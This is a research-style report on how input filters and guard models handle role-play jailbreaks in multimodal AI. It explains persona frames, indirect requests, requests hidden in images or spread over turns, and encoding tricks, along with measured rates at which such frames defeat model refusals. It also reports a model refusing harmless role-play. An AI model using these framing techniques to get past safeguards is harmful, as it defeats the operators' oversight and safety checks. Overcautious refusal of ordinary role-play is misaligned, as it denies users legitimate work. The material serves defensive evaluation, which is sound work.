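# Input moderation and text-based role-play jailbreaks in multimodal AI systems

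## The parts of a guarded multimodal system and the role-play prompts it faces

A role-play jailbreak is a prompt that asks an AI model to answer as a character, or from inside a story, so that the model gives help it would otherwise refuse. Input moderation, one defence against it, uses a separate program to check what the user sends and decide whether the main model gets to answer. Research on both developed around text-only chatbots. Many current systems are multimodal, meaning they take in or produce more than one kind of material, such as text, images and sound. A check designed for typed sentences may cover only part of what reaches the model in these systems.

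### One message through the system

When a user sends a photograph with a typed question to a guarded system, an input filter inspects all or part of the message, then allows or blocks the message. Simple filters look for keywords. Many newer ones are guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. If the filter blocks the message, the user typically gets a stock refusal.

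If the filter allows it, the message goes on to the main model. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design for models that answer in text. An encoder turns the picture or recording into a compact numerical representation, a connecting module converts that into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. Other systems produce images or video, and some accept and produce any mix of media. The main model is also a line of defence, because its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. Finally, an output filter checks the answer and can stop it before the user sees it.

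*OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a benchmark for multimodal attacks and defences, calls the filters "off-model" defences and the safety built into the model "on-model". Developers can attach an off-model filter to many models, but the filter adds some delay.

Commercial systems follow this outline with variations. According to the system card (a developer's safety report) for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the system can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A monitor that handles both text and images then checks everything that goes into the generator, as well as the finished image. Voice systems fit the outline less neatly because there may be no moment when the message ends and the answer begins. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers models that listen and speak at the same time, so the checks on input and output run during the conversation. When they detect something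 potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists cards for the successors to both products, ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1.

Filters differ in how much of a message they read. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, for a video generator, lists audio transcripts among the inputs its safety models check. A transcript keeps the words but omits tone of voice and background noise. A filter that reads only typed text misses photographs, including any writing in them.

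### Jailbreaks, persona frames and ordinary role-play

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content that its safety training and surrounding filters are meant to prevent. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the attacker searches for an input $x$ that maximizes the harm score of the model's output, $S_{harm}(M(x))$, while keeping the input's visible toxicity, $S_{tox}(x)$, below a threshold $\epsilon$. A filter that scores how harmful a prompt looks is therefore measuring the quantity that the attacker is trying to keep low.

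Role-play is one way to do this. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) study what they call a "roleplay wrapper", which is a persona, a scenario and response instructions placed around a request. This report uses the term "persona frame" for this. In a harmless example, a family's shared assistant has the date of a surprise party for Ana and instructions to keep it from her. Ana asks the assistant to play a butler (the persona) in a country house full of guests (the scenario) and to reply in the butler's voice (the response instructions). Any request she then makes falls within that frame.

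A role-play frame is not objectionable by itself. People ask models to play characters when they draft a villain's dialogue, run a tabletop game, practise a job interview in a foreign language, let a class question a historical figure, or chat with a companion character. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that developers train some models specifically to take on roles. To separate the frame from the goal of the request, they paired each harmful request with a harmless one and put both into identical frames. The paired requests had the same topic and grammatical form and asked for the same kind of output, so they differed only in their goal.

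A filter cannot treat role-play as itself a violation. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes role-play among real users as "common but not malicious" and includes 100 role-play prompts in a set of 1,000 harmless ones for testing filters.

Chowdhury and colleagues use a practical test for whether a piece of role-play is a jailbreak. They first send the harmful request without the role-play frame and keep it only if the model refuses, since otherwise there is no refusal to get around. They then send the request again inside the frame. If the model no longer refuses, the frame has reversed the refusal. They count harmful compliance separately, because a model that stops refusing may still give an evasive or useless answer. The test assumes that someone can state the request plainly outside the story, which is not always possible.

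Attackers reach for this technique often. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and collected 1,364 conversations. They sorted the techniques into families, one of which covers three related moves:

- role play, where the model acts as a particular individual or as a different AI;
- fictional framing, where the request comes inside a joke, a story or an imagined scenario;
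- benign context framing, where the request comes dressed as something low in risk, such as academic research or a controlled experiment.

This family appeared in 696 conversations, or 51% of the total, and 105 of those succeeded (15.1%). Students who asked without using any technique succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations (6.4%). The gap suggests that framing helps, but it is hard to say by how much because most conversations mixed several techniques and the students chose which to use on which task. Some of the tasks were innocuous, such as extracting a hidden word that the model was instructed to protect. The 15.1% rate comes from students attacking one small model and shouldn't be applied to the guarded commercial systems above.

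### Three routes of attack

Attacks on multimodal models take three routes. In an attack by wording, the attacker phrases text so that the model complies with a request it should refuse. In an attack by embedded content, the attacker places the request, or the material that gives it meaning, in an image or a recording. In an attack by perturbation, the attacker slightly changes the pixels or the sound wave in ways that shift the model's behaviour but that a person would barely notice, if at all.

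*Visual-RolePlay* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks on image-reading models in much the same way. Audio attacks fit the division less neatly, partly because transcription errors have no obvious counterpart in typed text. According to *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), attackers can exploit the meaning of speech, but also acoustic variation, signal-processing artefacts and errors in transcription or perception.

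Role-play belongs to the wording route, but it also uses embedded content when part of the persona frame is moved out of the text. Ma and colleagues tested prompts whose typed part was a harmless-looking instruction to play the person in the picture, while the picture contained the character description and the request. A filter that reads only the typed part would find some role-play but no harmful request. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why such prompts may succeed: safety training is commonly strongest for text, and attackers can spread their intent across text and image so that a check on either alone does not easily detect it.

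The sections below cover the wording of role-play prompts and how that wording is put into images and recordings. They cover perturbation attacks only briefly, since those need other defences, such as purifiers that clean an image before the model processes it.

### Explicit and indirect requests

Ana has her butler. She can now ask in either of two ways.

An explicit request states its aim in plain words, whether or not a persona frame surrounds it. For example, a user might ask, "On what date is my surprise party?" A role-play with a butler and a country house changes the setting, but the question still states her aim, so a filter that looked past the fiction could detect it.

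Or she can ask the butler only what she should wear on each day of the coming week. If he suggests everyday clothes until Thursday and the good dress on Thursday, she knows the party is on Thursday. This is an indirect request, meaning that a reader must infer its aim. It never uses the words "party", "date" or "secret". To catch it, a filter would need the information that a date is protected and would have to infer that a wardrobe plan would reveal it. Someone with no party to discover could ask the same question for ordinary reasons, so a filter that blocked every question about clothes would mostly frustrate people asking harmless questions.

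A request can be direct or indirect, with or without a persona frame. Ana could ask the wardrobe question or ask for the date without involving the butler. Framing and indirectness are easy to confuse because both get described as "hiding" a request in a story, but they make filtering difficult for different reasons. When an explicit request appears inside a persona frame, the evidence is in the text, and a filter that allows it has misclassified that text. An indirect request leaves some of the evidence out, so reading the same words more carefully may not recover it.

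Published categories do not exactly match this distinction. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a comparative study of jailbreak filters, groups prompts that disguise intent within the query as "implicit jailbreaks". The group includes prompts that work through clues, which are indirect in the sense used here, as well as requests in code or translated into languages where safety training is weak. Translated and coded requests are still explicit in the sense used here, because anyone who knows the language or undoes the code finds a phrase that states the aim.

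Whether a request counts as indirect also depends partly on how much of the conversation the filter checks. Giarrusso and colleagues describe attacks that spread the intent over several harmless-looking turns, so that it becomes plain only late in the exchange. A filter that checks each message separately may therefore receive a series of indirect requests that would amount to an explicit one if it checked the whole conversation.

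### Pass rate, attack success rate and false positive rate

Evaluations of filters use three measures. The pass rate is the share of test attacks that the filter lets through, regardless of how the model then answers. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that end in a harmful and relevant answer. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocks. Wang and colleagues define all three in nearly these terms, and *SelfGrader* (2026), which presents a jailbreak detector, reports them along with the delay the filter adds and the memory it uses.

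The answer must be relevant because role-play makes false successes likely. A model playing a rude character may produce something offensive that has nothing to do with the question. Ma and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if one model rates the answer harmful and another finds that it addresses the original request. The person or model that makes such decisions is called the judge, and judges differ in strictness. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as successes, so a laxer rule would give higher success rates.

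In an invented example, testers send 100 attacks and 200 harmless prompts through a system that filters both input and output.

| Stage | What happens | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter, attacks | blocks 60, allows 40 | pass rate 40% |
| Main model | refuses 28 of the 40, answers 12 harmfully | |
| Output filter | stops 4 of the 12, allows 8 | attack success rate 8% |
| Input filter, harmless prompts | blocks 10 of 200 | false positive rate 5% |

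None of these rates means much alone. A filter that blocks everything has a pass rate of zero, but its false positive rate is 100%. The attack success rate can be zero even when the filter blocks nothing and has a pass rate of 100%, if the model behind it refuses every attack.

Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful if and only if the filter returns "allow" and the judge finds that the model's response meets the harmful goal. They sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, checking the input. Llama Guard let 56.3% of the prompts through, but only 6.2% of all the prompts succeeded, so reading the pass rate as a rate of harm would overstate the harm about ninefold. Llama Guard blocked over 40% of the prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, since only 7.8% of the prompts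 succeeded with no filter at all.

Chang and colleagues ran one test in which the model's refusals played no part. They used only prompts that had already drawn unsafe answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a model they chose partly for its weak safety training. The input check of Llama Guard 4, a later version, missed 40.8% of these prompts. Its output check added little, catching 13.7% of those misses, so about 35% of the attacks got past both.

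An overall false positive rate can also hide a filter's errors on role-play prompts. On their harmless prompts, Chang and colleagues measured rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard (a small input classifier from Meta), 1.6% for their own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. These rates are low, but only a tenth of the prompts involved role-play. A filter could block one in ten of the harmless role-play prompts, allow all the other prompts, and still have a false positive rate of 1%.

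## How a text filter reaches its verdict and where its threshold is set

Whether a filter blocks a harmless role-play prompt depends on how it scores the text and how high the score must be before it blocks. Text filters include word lists, classifiers that score a prompt in fixed categories, guard models that apply a written policy, and guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

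### Word rules and category scores

A word rule blocks any prompt that contains an entry on a list. It is fast, takes little compute, and lets the operator see exactly why it blocked something, but it also blocks many innocent prompts. A rule against "kill" blocks a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, an example from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). It also blocks a novelist who uses the word in a prompt about a murder mystery. The operator can't make the rule slightly less strict, because a prompt either contains the word or doesn't.

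A classifier learns from labelled examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the moderation model that OpenAI offered to developers at the time. It scores a text in eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and very graphic violence. An operator can set a threshold for each category or compare the highest score, $\hat{y} = \max_c \hat{y}_c$, with a single threshold. OpenAI's later omni-moderation model still scores each category and also accepts images, according to *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024).

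Most of the work went into finding harmful examples. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so people labelling random prompts would rarely have seen either. The team therefore labelled some prompts chosen at random, some that its current model scored high, and some that the model scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. For rare categories, this method found up to 22 times more harmful samples.

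Individual words still caused the classifier to make errors. An early version scored the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, and the team had to add contrasting examples to correct it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that a guard that screens model answers still raised false alarms on "coke" meaning the drink and on "kill the lights".

Fiction causes a different problem, because a classifier can label a sentence correctly and still block a villain's dialogue that the service would otherwise have written. Under OpenAI's labelling rules, for example, "I will kill you" counts as violence, although Markov and colleagues acknowledge that it may be acceptable in a story.

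### Llama Guard: from a written policy to a score

Guard models made the policy part of the input. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started from Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and trained it to classify conversations. Meta's red team, staff who test systems by attacking them, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for the purpose, and the developers held back a quarter for testing. Each time Llama Guard runs, its prompt has four parts:

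1. the task, which is to assess either the user's messages or the model's;
2. the policy, a numbered list of categories with a description of what is and isn't allowed in each;
3. the conversation, which may have one turn or many;
4. the output format, which requires "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the violated categories on the second.

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, so the probability of "unsafe" in first position can serve as a score:

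$$s = P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{task, policy, conversation, format})$$

The filter blocks the message if $s \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold.

Suppose a policy protects the date of Ana's party, and the filter gives her request to the butler a probability of 0.30 for "unsafe" and 0.70 for "safe". An operator who reads only the more likely word lets the message through. With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.25, the filter blocks the same message with no change to the model, but it also blocks a harmless request for a butler's dinner announcement that scored 0.27.

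Inan and colleagues compared filters without choosing a threshold for each. They measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of harmful prompts caught. For attacks, recall is 100% minus the pass rate. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the filter's performance, with 1 as a perfect score. On Llama Guard's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's model scored 0.856, but Llama Guard reached 0.872 when its prompt included a few examples for each category. A filter seems to do best under the policy it was built for, and a filter that takes its policy as part of the prompt can partly adapt to another policy without retraining.

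Llama Guard was trained to judge text only by the categories in the policy it is given. In some training examples, the developers deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the correct answer to "safe". A fiction service could therefore narrow the violence category instead of turning the filter off. But Llama Guard is a language model, and Inan and colleagues warn that instructions in an attacker's text may alter or bypass its verdict.

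The choice of threshold can greatly change a detector's results. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for attacks that combine images and text. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 increased precision from 75% to 99% but reduced recall from 100% to 69%. Some systems set several thresholds. *PGuard* (2026), a guard from Alibaba, has one for each risk category, with separate settings for prompts and answers.

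### Harmful content and attempts at manipulation

Filters can look for harmful content or for an attempt to manipulate the model, and a prompt can contain either one without the other.

| | No manipulation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless aim | Asking a butler character to announce dinner | Trying to override the assistant's instructions so that it answers only in rhyme |
| Harmful aim | Asking plainly for help with a burglary | Using a jailbreak to get the same help |

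OpenAI's 2022 model looks for certain categories of content, and a politely worded request for help with a crime may fit none of them because it contains no hate, threats or sexual material. When Inan and colleagues tested the model on prompts about guns and illegal weapons, it scored 0.035 on the measure above, against 0.798 for Llama Guard. Rao and colleagues found a similar gap using F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only when both are. The OpenAI model had an F1 of 79.0% on OpenAI's own test set and 9.6% on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful behaviour. These results make it a poor choice as the only filter against jailbreaks, though they don't show that it classifies hateful or sexual text badly.

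Other systems label manipulation separately. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard with a "jailbreak" category for explicit attempts to override the model's instructions. The category applies only to inputs, since a harmful answer is not itself a jailbreak. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) predicts the type of harm and the jailbreak strategy as separate labels.

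Persona frames don't fit clearly under either target. Asking for a butler persona is not an attempt to override anything, but many jailbreaks use characters, and a filter trained on jailbreaks may learn to treat characters as a warning sign. Rao and colleagues built the training data for their guard, WildGuard, to prevent this. They used a tool that extracts jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations and rewrites plain prompts with two to seven of those tactics at a time. They ran it on both harmful and harmless prompts. The prompt-only training items include 11,289 harmful and 11,411 harmless prompts in jailbreak style, so the style alone is almost no help in predicting the correct label.

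The test set has both styles too. The figures are F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts.

| Filter | Plain prompts | Jailbreak-style prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.5% | 32.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4 with a classification prompt | 93.4% | 81.6% |
| WildGuard | 91.7% | 85.5% |

WildGuard had an advantage here, because the same process produced its training and test prompts. Retraining the guard without the jailbreak-style data gives a better indication of what that data contributed. Its F1 on jailbreak-style prompts fell from 85.5% to 77.1%, but it kept most of its lead over Llama Guard 2, so the rest of the training data (or its resemblance to the test) must account for much of that lead.

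### "Controversial" as a third verdict

People often disagree about whether a prompt is harmful. Three annotators labelled each item in WildGuard's test set, and their agreement on prompts was 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A filter with two verdicts has to classify every disputed prompt as either harmful or not.

Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's rules. To find such cases, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team split more than 1.19 million training samples in half and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one model stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and samples on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore reflects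 disagreement between stricter and looser models, which may not match disagreement among human readers.

The operator chooses whether to treat these prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), which works like a threshold with two settings. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 69.5% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On another test set, Aegis, strict mode did better, with 90.8% against 76.3%. The two sets use different boundaries between safe and unsafe, so much of the apparent difference in quality comes from differences in policy.

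*RealGuard* (2026) shows the same trade-off on a combined set of requests. In strict mode this version of Qwen3Guard caught 94.6% of harmful requests and classified 85.7% of all requests correctly. Loose mode caught only 78.3% but got 91.3% right overall, because it raised fewer false alarms.

Strict mode suits an operator who wants to stop risky prompts before the model sees them. Loose mode relies on the model to answer borderline prompts safely. For a fiction service, where violent scenes may be ordinary, loose mode with a check on the answer seems the more sensible starting point. An operator could also send controversial prompts to a slower, more careful check.

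### Guards that reason before deciding

Some newer guards write out an analysis before giving a verdict. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts in the required format and giving it no example reasoning to copy. They also kept changing the safety policy by shuffling the category numbers and removing some categories, and they expected the guard to name the risk itself when the right category was missing. A guard that had only memorized the original list would have done badly.

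Reasoning could help with persona frames, since the guard can work out what the character is supposed to provide before it judges the request. It also adds delay, because the main model can't start until the guard has generated its analysis. *PGuard* describes a compromise in which a fast check covers all traffic and only flagged content goes to a reasoning guard. Reasoning also makes the threshold harder to use, because the probability of "unsafe" depends on the guard's analysis. If that analysis has already reached a conclusion, the probability may be so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold has little effect.

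### The leading guard models in 2026

Llama Guard, WildGuard and OpenAI's 2022 model are now mainly of historical interest, though WildGuard still performs well in comparisons. Two reports from November 2026 give the fullest rankings. The figures below are average F1 scores for prompts, and a dash means the report did not compare that guard.

| Guard | Seven prompt test sets, Lenin and colleagues | Six prompt test sets, *PGuard* | Two jailbreak test sets, *PGuard* |
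|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 (4B) | 92.1% | – | – |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | 87.0% | 82.9% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 86.2% | 81.4% | 92.8% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 85.8% | 81.0% | 89.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | – | 83.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 75.9% | – | – |

HaloGuard 1.0 has the highest score on general prompts, but Lenin and colleagues are reporting on their own product, and they compare it with Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0% for the 8B model, using the better mode on each test set. That figure overstates Qwen3Guard's performance, because an operator can't switch modes according to which benchmark a prompt came from. The true gap is probably between two and six points.

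YuFeng-XGuard performs best on jailbreaks among the guards compared. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents it as a guard centred on reasoning, but the guards also differ in training data, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is the cause. The tests also used prompts fixed in advance, so attackers couldn't change them after a block.

Qwen3Guard is the guard most often used for comparison, and it has done well in tests by other developers. *Exstill* (2026) found the 4B version of Qwen3Guard stronger than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning guard. Exstill's developers had little reason to favour Qwen3Guard, because they were also testing their own guard, which came a close second.

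An average score can hide how often a filter flags harmless content and how often it misses harmful content. In one test from *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), Qwen3Guard's 4B version flagged 4% of harmless items and missed 18% of harmful ones, while Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety flagged 11% and missed 16%. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards and found that Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 blocked far too much safe content. All these rankings leave out filters that companies keep private, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so they can't show which filter is best overall.

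### The threshold when attacks are rare

When jailbreaks are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is only 1%. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks, and its filter catches 90% of the jailbreaks. That gives 900 correct alarms. The filter also flags 1% of the other 999,000 prompts, which adds 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of all its alarms are correct.

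In general, if $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, $r$ the share of jailbreaks caught and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is small, precision depends heavily on the false positive rate $f$. Cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.1% leaves 999 false alarms and raises precision to about 47%. Catching every jailbreak with $f$ still at 1% would raise precision to only about 9%.

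Hateful threats made up 0.017% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, about a sixth of the share assumed in the example. With the same filter, only about 1.5% of the alarms for that category would be correct.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but normally lets more attacks through. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% while still catching 90% of attacks takes a better filter. The table compares two filters with published error rates on the same million prompts.

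| Filter | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, 1% false positives | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Example, 0.1% false positives | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (0.8B), catching 90.5% with 4.3% false positives | 905 | 42,957 | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4, catching 59.2% with 0.1% false positives | 592 | 999 | 37% |

The Llama Guard 4 rates come from Chang and colleagues' test of its input check, and the HaloGuard rates come from its developers. The two sources used different prompts, so the rows illustrate the arithmetic but don't show which guard is better.

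HaloGuard's 4.3% may also be too pessimistic for everyday use, because test sets contain more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic does. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared the share of harmful prompts a guard blocked with the share of harmless prompts it blocked. For one text guard, the gap was 87 percentage points when the harmless prompts were ordinary and 22 points when they were deliberately difficult.

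However, the rate isn't always low for ordinary prompts. *PGuard* reports that versions of its guard blocked an average of between 3.69% and 5.05% of prompts from two sets treated as harmless, the Alpaca instructions and the WildChat collection of real conversations. Qwen3Guard blocked more. The full WildChat collection includes jailbreak attempts, so unless the testers removed them all, some of those blocks were correct.

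An operator's response to an alarm can matter as much as the threshold. If the system refuses every flagged prompt, the 9,990 false alarms in the example become refusals of harmless prompts. Suppose the operator instead sends all 10,890 flagged prompts to a second filter that keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 810 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so about 62% are correct. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the second filter may well make the same mistake as the first on a prompt such as a violent bedtime story.

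### False alarms on harmless role-play

Jing and colleagues provide one of the few direct measurements of how detectors classify role-play. They started with 218 harmless image-question pairs and made two new versions of each. One was a role-play version, with instructions to take a role, use a certain style or observe some limit on behaviour. The other used alarming words for a harmless purpose. Four detectors then classified the results.

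| Detector | False positives, role-play | False positives, alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 6.9% | 18.3% |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 8.7% | 54.1% |
| HiddenDetect-7B | 11.5% | 44.5% |
| JailDAM | 33.9% | 81.7% |

These detectors process images as well as text, so their rates may not apply to a text filter such as Qwen3Guard. Still, every detector had more trouble with alarming words than with role-play. The test did not combine the two, though fiction often does. For example, a scene in which a detective questions a poisoner involves both playing a character and using the vocabulary of poisoning.

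Rao and colleagues tested text filters by sending 250 harmless prompts, rewritten with jailbreak tactics, to the open model Tulu 2. Without a filter, Tulu 2 refused none of them, so any refusals came from the filter they added. With WildGuard checking prompts and answers, the system refused 0.4% of the harmless prompts, or one prompt. With Llama Guard 2 it refused 0.8%, and with the stricter version of Nvidia's Aegis guard 16%. But 53.1% of the harmful prompts in the same test still succeeded with Llama Guard 2, compared with 2.4% with WildGuard. So a filter can let through harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wording and still stop most attacks, at least when the tactics resemble those in its training data.

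Several other guards have been tested on XSTest, which *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes as 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Many of the safe prompts use a dangerous-sounding word innocently. A reasoning guard called Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts, according to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). *PGuard* reports false-positive rates between 6.1% and 15.4% on prompts for its own versions, averaged across XSTest and a similar set. These tests are useful for fiction because stories often contain dangerous-sounding words, but they provide little evidence about persona frames.

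Role-play also tends to run over many messages, and the filter could wrongly block any of them. With a false positive rate of 1% per message, a harmless conversation of 30 messages has a $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or 26%, chance of at least one block. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 3%. Real errors would probably cluster, because the same character and setting stay in the conversation. Fewer users would then be blocked, but those who were might be unable to continue their story.

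A service could avoid this problem by blocking every persona frame, but most of the prompts it blocked would be harmless. Suppose a tenth of its harmless prompts involve role-play, as in Chang and colleagues' test set, though that share was a design choice and real services will vary. Of the million prompts, 999,000 are harmless, and the rule would block 99,900 of them. Even if all 1,000 jailbreaks used a persona frame, 99% of the blocked prompts would be harmless. The service would refuse job interview practice and classroom conversations with historical figures, and a companion app would be nearly useless.

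The rule would also miss many attacks, since about half of the attack conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues collected did not use this kind of framing. Attackers who did rely on a character could switch to another method, while someone who wanted help with a murder mystery would have no alternative.

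## What a persona frame changes inside the model

The main model refuses many harmful prompts on its own, but how many depends heavily on the prompts. Fewer than one in ten of Wang and colleagues' jailbreak prompts succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a filter. With Chowdhury and colleagues' four persona frames, the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful help with 69% of requests from one test set and 90% from another. The two studies judged answers by different rules, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Every filter blocks some harmless prompts, but a low success rate on one set of jailbreaks isn't enough evidence that an operator can rely on the model's training alone.

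### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that trained refusals fail for two reasons, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can turn them into competing objectives. Ana's instruction to reply in the butler's voice is a mild example, because it is harmless but a stock refusal would break it. Once a model has started a cooperative answer, its training on ordinary text also favours continuing, since such text rarely reverses suddenly.

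Wei and colleagues tested this idea with rules about the form of the answer that left little room for a normal refusal. GPT-4 answered 25% of harmful prompts with these rules and none when the rules were reversed.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. For example, a model may have learned to read an encoding that never appeared in its safety examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. The more capable GPT-4 could understand them and gave harmful answers to 34% of them.

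The full test used 32 harmful prompts adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. For every prompt, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3, then Anthropic's latest model. Four of the attacks were popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing site. The most successful of these four got GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers to 97% of the prompts, GPT-4 to 75% and Claude to none.

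Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Wei and colleagues report that role-play attacks on it never succeeded, although their results list a 9% success rate for one of the four. Claude also refused a harmless control prompt inside these role-play frames, so the training seems to have made it refuse some ordinary role-play too. Other kinds of attack still worked on it.

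Wei and colleagues argued that larger models wouldn't solve the problem. InstructGPT, the OpenAI training method on which they say GPT-4 was based, maximizes roughly

$$\text{reward} - \beta \cdot (\text{distance from the starting model}) + \gamma \cdot (\text{fit to the pretraining text})$$

The reward term in the training objective favours helpful and safe answers, while the other two terms keep the model close to what it learned earlier. Training therefore trades safety off against other goals, whatever the model's size. A more capable model can also interpret a request in more ways, and safety training has to cover all of them.

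The models in that study are long out of date, and Wei and colleagues tested them without access to their weights or training data. Later papers still use the study's explanation. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey, applied it to multimodal models, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalization to explain why techniques that a model resists one at a time may work in combination. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are insufficiently understood.

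### Refusals with and without a frame

Chowdhury and colleagues used open models, so they could examine the models' internal workings. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public test sets, and put each request into four frames. All four frames cast the model as a professional or scholar, so they are rather different from a companion character or a tabletop game. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

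| Model | Test set | Refused, no frame | Refused, mean of four frames | Range across frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.8–13.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.4–12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0–17.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | AdvBench | 99.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 54.2% | 10.4% | 1.0–21.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | HarmBench | 41.0% | 5.9% | 0–20.0% |
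| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 49.5% | 4.8% | 0–14.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 69.8% | 0% | 0% |

Mean refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% on plain requests, but only from 0% to 10.4% on requests framed as role-play. Qwen3 had the highest refusal rate on plain requests and the lowest on framed ones, so a model's refusal rate on plain requests is a poor guide to how it will handle role-play. Even when Qwen3 reasoned before answering, it refused no more than 0.5% of the framed requests.

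Some of the starting refusal rates are doubtful. For every model except Qwen3, the team counted refusals by matching typical phrases. In a separate run on about half of the AdvBench requests, a language model classified the answers instead, and Gemma's refusal rate on plain requests was 98.8%, against 52.7% in the table. The phrase matching probably missed many of Gemma's refusals, in which case the frames had a larger effect on Gemma than the table suggests.

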